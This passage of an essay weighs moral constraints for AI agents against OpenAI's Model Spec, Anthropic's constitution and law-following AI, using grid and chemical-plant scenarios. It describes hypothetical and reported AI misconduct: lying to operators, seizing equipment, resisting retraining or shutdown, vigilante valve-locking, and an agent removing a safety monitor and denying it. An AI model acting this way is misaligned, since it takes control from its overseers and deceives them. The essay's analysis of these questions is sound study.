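Kant holds that the ban applies whatever the stakes. A few philosophers go further and deny that a million deaths are a million times worse than one, because each person suffers only his or her own death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most deontologists reject the conclusion that our duty to save many people is no stronger than our duty to save a few.

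Defenders of a constraint have better replies than these. The main one is that designers were choosing a policy for every case in which the system believes a catastrophe is coming, and in most of those cases it would be mistaken or deceived. But even if that makes the constraint the best policy available, refusing is just as disastrous when the system is right.

They can also say that a laboratory holding a deadly virus should have several barriers and a person on duty with the authority to seal the wing, rather than rely on one machine to contain it. Following this advice would prevent more deaths than any change to the software's ethics, but some laboratories won't follow it.

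Another reply is that a constraint does good every day, because it discourages people from faking emergencies and means that no one nearby has to fear what the machine might reason itself into doing. That benefit is real, but it might not always outweigh the harm done when the constraint stops an AI from averting a catastrophe. As people hand more equipment to systems that react faster than they can, there will be more emergencies in which only a machine could act in time. A constraint that was worth having when such emergencies were extremely rare might stop being worth having as they become more common, and no one knows how rare they will be.

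The designers may also owe something to the people who die. They knew their rule might one day let a great many people die, and on the dirty hands view they could have been right to choose it and still have wronged those people. Designers who allow exceptions are in a similar position towards anyone the machine kills on a false alarm.

### Whether the machine must also prevent killing

It may seem odd to forbid a machine to kill three people because killing is so terrible, even when obeying means that hundreds of millions die. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) presents a smaller version of this puzzle. Five people are each about to murder someone, and a sixth, Protagonist, can prevent all five murders only by killing another innocent person. If Protagonist obeys the constraint against killing, five victims die instead of one.

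If designers responded by giving the machine an equally strong duty to prevent killings, it would have to compare the killings it commits with those it prevents, and Protagonist's machine would kill one person to stop five murders. The ban would become an instruction to minimise killing. A machine can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, whereas duties to prevent harm can conflict with the prohibitions and with one another. These duties also have no natural limit, so an AI with an absolute duty to prevent murder would have a reason to watch everyone all the time.

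Even a rule that covers only the AI's own killings needs careful wording. D'Alessandro notes that several philosophers think we should violate a few people's rights now if that is the only way to keep ourselves from violating more people's rights later. Suppose an AI following this principle learned that the army planned to retrain it to fly armed drones. It could kill the officer in charge to prevent a thousand killings by its future self, and it would certainly have a reason to resist the retraining. To avoid this, the rule has to forbid each killing, even one that would reduce the total number the AI commits over its lifetime.

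The line between killing and letting die is also hard to draw. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses a financial adviser who mistakenly thinks you want to pay to save a stranger's life. He is on his way to make the donation when you call and correct him. It isn't obvious whether correcting him does harm or only allows it.

Many deontologists also permit turning a runaway trolley away from five people towards one, because this only redirects an existing danger. The grid system could likewise describe cutting off the hospital as moving a blackout from a whole region to one district. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that people can exploit such distinctions to do what morality would otherwise forbid, and a machine with a strong reason to make the cut might do the same. A ban on cutting off any hospital without authorisation leaves less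 room for argument than a ban on killing, though it covers far fewer cases.

A ban on killing doesn't by itself require anyone to save a life. In the encyclopedia's example, a passer-by who leaves a baby lying face down in a puddle hasn't killed the baby. Barrington's rule handles this case well because his system treats a death as bad even when it breaches no duty, so a machine would pick the baby up unless a better action was available.

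For the same reason, the grid system would still try hard to save the 2,000 people. It would look for other ways to reduce the load and keep calling the duty manager. But it might also lie to the operators about the generators, or take control of equipment it has no permission to use, since a ban on killing doesn't cover either. Designers would probably want to forbid these actions too, though on some nights one of them will be the only harmless way to keep the power on.

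## OpenAI's Model Spec and its rivals

Companies that release AI models have already had to put rules like these in writing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and trains them to follow it. It has issued eight versions since May 2024. It organised the latest, dated 29 October 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care.

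OpenAI comes close to ruling out drastic unilateral action by its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's aim but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command instead, even when some people would disagree with the result.

### The chain of command and the firm boundaries

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

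- **Root.** No message can override these rules, which come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies. Most of them are prohibitions.
- **System.** OpenAI sets these rules for a particular product or age group.
- **Developer.** These come from a company that builds its own product on the model.
- **User.** These come from the person using it, or are defaults that the person can explicitly change.
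- **Guideline.** These are weak defaults that the context alone can change.

Instructions at a higher level of authority override those at a lower level. Text the model reads in a file or on a web page has no authority unless someone with authority delegates some to it.

The firmest boundaries concern what people may use the models for. OpenAI says they should never help with mass killing, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or mass surveillance, and that humanity should stay in control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds these red lines unchanged in the latest version and the hierarchy fundamentally the same. (He blogs as thezvi and has also reviewed Anthropic's constitution.)

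Other root rules in the 2025 version limit what a model does on its own. For a long task, it needs an agreed scope that covers what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must ask. It may not go outside that scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Each scope has a time limit, after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. A grid system that followed these rules would leave the hospital's power on until its operators approved the cut, even if it was sure the blackout was coming.

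OpenAI also anticipated that people might invent high stakes. It gives the claim that thousands of people will die unless the model acts as an example of an argument that must not change how the model applies the higher rules. This protects the model from liars, but the claim has no more effect when it is true.

### What changed in October 2026

The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most here.

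| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Being stopped or corrected | The model must not try to evade shutdown, and agents it delegates work to must obey orders to stop | A separate root rule requires the model to help authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it |
| Limiting side effects | Root rule | User-level rule |
| Signs that a task is only a simulation | The model treats side effects as real unless told otherwise | The same, as a root rule |

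The rule on correction is the largest of these changes. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model must accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident, and that its judgement does not outrank legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing it. The model may not directly or indirectly hide relevant information from them, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring. The rule also covers human control over future models. A model that objects to a decision should raise its concern through a legitimate channel if one exists.

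This resembles Nayebi's ranked scores, in which waiting for approval counts for more than success at the task. Nayebi could prove what his idealised agent would do, but OpenAI has to train a model to apply a written paragraph.

The rule on side effects has moved to the user level, so users can now waive it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model still needs explicit and specific permission before it harms other people more than social norms allow. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he mentions Claude Opus's assessment, when he consulted it, that the change makes no practical difference because users could already permit such effects. That seems right, since the 2025 version let users agree on acceptable side effects as part of the scope. But protection for outsiders now depends more on the other root rules.

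The rule about simulations addresses the failure in the British security tests, where Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger it had decided was fictional. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the wording covers only "side" effects, since an action's intended effects can also hurt real people.

### When the model foresees serious harm

One root rule in the 2025 version tells the model to try proactively to prevent imminent real-world harm. The rule is broadly worded, but its examples are nearly all about speaking up. If a video call shows a user working under unstable scaffolding, the model should warn them. If a user walks away from a lit stove, it should keep quiet until black smoke comes from the pan. If a frightened user reports a stranger outside the house late at night, it should tell the user to call the emergency services. OpenAI marks the reply "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as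 overstepping.

Another root rule forbids the model to act as an enforcer of law or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. OpenAI keeps that role for itself, using automated systems to look for misuse, and it may report an imminent threat to the police after human staff have reviewed the case. 日本時事新聞 does not mention this ban among the changes of October 2026, but the ban fits well with the new duty to defer to overseers.

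### An agent at a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical company uses an OpenAI agent to schedule pumps and keep records at one of its plants. The agent can send email and operate the valves. While checking invoices, it finds a memo from the plant manager, who plans to empty tanks of toxic waste into the river at midnight, just upstream of where a town draws its drinking water. In the memo, the manager estimates that the waste will poison 3,000 people and explains how to blame a leak. The manager then tells the agent to schedule the pumps.

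The agent must refuse, because the root rules forbid it to help with serious crimes and neither the manager nor the company can override those rules. It should also refuse openly, because pretending to agree and then scheduling the wrong pumps would be deception.

The case is harder if the memo is ambiguous. Under the 2025 version, the model should normally assume good intentions, and it may not decide whether to help by asking users what they intend. It may ask for confirmation before a step with serious consequences. So it could ask whether the manager knows that the town drinks from the river, but not whether he means to poison anyone.

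The Model Spec allows the agent to warn people, and its rule on imminent harm probably requires it. The manager already knows the danger, so the useful warning would go to someone above him. The 2026 version favours raising concerns through legitimate channels, but it is unclear whether this covers a crime by a human. Mowshowitz describes the rule as one for flagging misaligned AI, weakened oversight or disagreement with a decision. The agent does disagree with the manager's decision, but it may have no channel to use if the company has given it no other contact.

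An email to the water company would probably save the town, and it would leave people to decide what to do next. The ban on whistleblowing rules it out unless someone with authority has asked for such reports. If the chemical company had told the agent to report every planned discharge to the water company, the agent would only be following instructions by sending the email. Without such a request, the town depends on OpenAI's own monitoring, and a reviewer would have to notice the conversation and call the police before midnight.

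Closing the valves and locking the manager out would be vigilantism and would exceed the agreed scope, though the rule about preventing imminent harm might seem to favour it. When two root rules conflict, OpenAI instructs the model to "default to inaction". If it does, the manager opens the valves by hand and 3,000 people are poisoned.

Even "inaction" is unclear in some versions of the story. Suppose the agent started the pumps at 11:50, believing the tanks held clean water, and read the memo five minutes later. Switching the pumps off is an action, yet leaving them on continues the poisoning. OpenAI would presumably want them off, because the agent would only be withdrawing its own help. If a manager switched them on again, the agent would not resist further.

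Finally, the manager might order the agent to delete the memo and shut itself down. The agent should accept the shutdown if he has authority over it. It has good reason to refuse to delete the memo, because the 2026 rule forbids hiding relevant information. However, the memo will help only if someone other than the manager later looks for it.

### Easy examples and limited tests

Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what OpenAI wants when the choice is difficult. 日本時事新聞 describes an example in which a user who once asked for help resisting impulsive orders of sweets now wants a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than simply ordering the cake or refusing. This is good advice for a low-stakes request, but it doesn't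 help an agent decide what to do about a poisoned river.

OpenAI also concedes that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports how well they complied in 596 short conversations testing 225 clauses. An automated grader scored each reply from 1 to 7, and scores of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent.

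The tests use everyday text conversations without tricks and leave out agents that operate equipment or software, so they provide almost no evidence about the chemical plant. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each clause is. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the company is exploring new ways to train models in the five values, with results to follow.

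### A model with values of its own

Anthropic trains its model Claude towards a good character and then adds firm limits. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. He thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the difference. OpenAI removed passages that asked its model to love humanity and be curious, and described the change as a cut to style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style, and would have given those passages more authority.

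The two approaches should lead to much the same behaviour at the chemical plant. Under its constitution, Claude should also openly refuse the manager's order, send no unauthorised report and leave the valves alone. But Claude is meant to refuse both because it cares about the townspeople and because a rule forbids it to help.

A model's concern for people matters most when no rule applies. A manager might find a way to hurt people that breaks no law and isn't on any company's list of prohibited actions. A model that only follows rules would help him, but one that cares about the people affected has a reason not to.

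### An agent that obeys the law

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues propose a different limit in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents to be loyal to their principals but to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They call an agent that breaks the law for its principal an "AI henchman". O'Keefe and his colleagues think current models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, so there is no longer a need to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier scholars had imagined. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents, as the law already does on corporations.

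A law-following design has an advantage over both companies' documents because legislatures make laws in public and courts interpret them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already includes a duty to comply with applicable laws, so the two designs overlap. In the plant example, a law-following agent would refuse because poisoning a town is a crime.

Whether the agent should do more depends on the country. German law punishes people who learn of a planned murder in time to prevent it and don't report it, while English law imposes no such general duty. If the German duty applied to machines, the agent would have to send the email that OpenAI forbids.

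The law also makes exceptions for emergencies, so an agent might lock the valves and argue that the defence of necessity made this lawful. Designers could follow the Israeli ruling on interrogators and bar software from treating that defence as advance permission. Without this rule, a law-following agent that misjudged an emergency could break the law while believing its action was legal.

### Which design makes a drastic act less likely

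A model that cares about humanity has a motive to lock the valves, and to resist its own developers if it becomes convinced that they are endangering humanity. Firm limits are supposed to prevent this, but they have to hold against a capable model that sees a good reason to get round them. The new Model Spec, in passages Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model takes choices away from people if it replaces their judgement about their own wishes, or about society's future, with its own. OpenAI also prefers obedience because training models to choose which orders to follow according to the company's view of the good would in effect mean deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

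An obedient model has less reason to seize control, but it is only as good as the people it obeys. Some invented figures show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that in every million deployments, ten principals order something terrible that no rule covers. An obedient model helps all ten. A model with its own values refuses nine of them, but it also wrongly takes control from *w* well-meaning principals. If every failure does equal harm, the model with its own values is safer only when

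1 + *w* < 10,

which means fewer than nine wrongful takeovers per million deployments. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, testers would need about 330,000 realistic trials without a single takeover. A model that refused the same nine orders and never took control would do better than either, with just one failure. It would still do nothing about principals who went ahead without its help.

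The 2026 tests don't settle the matter. A direct instruction restrained Mythos 5 far better than evidence that it was hurting a real person, which favours explicit rules. But in the same institute's simulated exercises, each company had one model that never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and another that tried in about a third of runs or more. Those models differ in many ways besides their guiding documents, and the labels overstate the difference between the companies' positions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

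### When the people in charge are the danger

The manager in the example had a company and a legal system above him. The case is harder when the people controlling the model have become the threat, because thieves have stolen it, conspirators have taken over the company, or the company's lawful directors have turned to crime.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz pointed out that whoever held the highest level of an earlier version's chain of command could change the other rules. By October 2025 the spec had root-level rules that even OpenAI's own system messages could not override, so an intruder could not remove them by typing a new instruction. But OpenAI can still rewrite them and train the next model on the new text, and the 2026 rule requires the present model to cooperate with its replacement.

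That rule protects only legitimate decisions, so somebody has to judge which ones are legitimate. If the model does, it is again using its private judgement to decide whom to obey, and a manipulator can try to persuade it that its real overseers have been overthrown. If the model doesn't, it will cooperate fully with a thief who has the right passwords.

Anthropic's constitution lets the model judge for itself but limits what it may do as a result. Given strong evidence that its normal chain of authority has been compromised, or that Anthropic itself is engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. It should still not lie, sabotage anything, or resist being retrained or shut down. If the model is wrong, its principals usually lose some work and can then correct it. This seems the best of the available answers, though withdrawing help can also be dangerous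 when the model is running a power grid.

Refusal can defeat illegitimate rulers who need the people refusing. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

Copies of an AI model could refuse even more effectively, because they would all stop at once. But a captured developer, like the grid company, could retrain its model until it obeyed, or switch to one that never refuses. In the 2025 version, OpenAI requires only its publicly deployed models to comply with the document, and writes that models without the usual restrictions can be very useful for safety testing. Outsiders would have trouble telling if a developer had switched to such a model. A researcher had given a private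 assurance that the published text was complete, and a reader responded in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by asking OpenAI to say so officially.

Refusal is enough only if the wrongdoers need the model and can't quickly replace it. O'Keefe and his colleagues would also legally bar governments from deploying agents willing to break the law for them. That would help as long as courts could still enforce the rule, but a successful coup would soon prevent them from doing so.

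None of this helps the town below the chemical plant, because the manager can open the valves without the agent. But a regulator could require every agent with access to such valves to notify the water company before any unusual discharge, and forbid plant managers to remove that instruction. The agent would then send the warning as part of its normal work, without having to decide that this case justified an exception to its rules.
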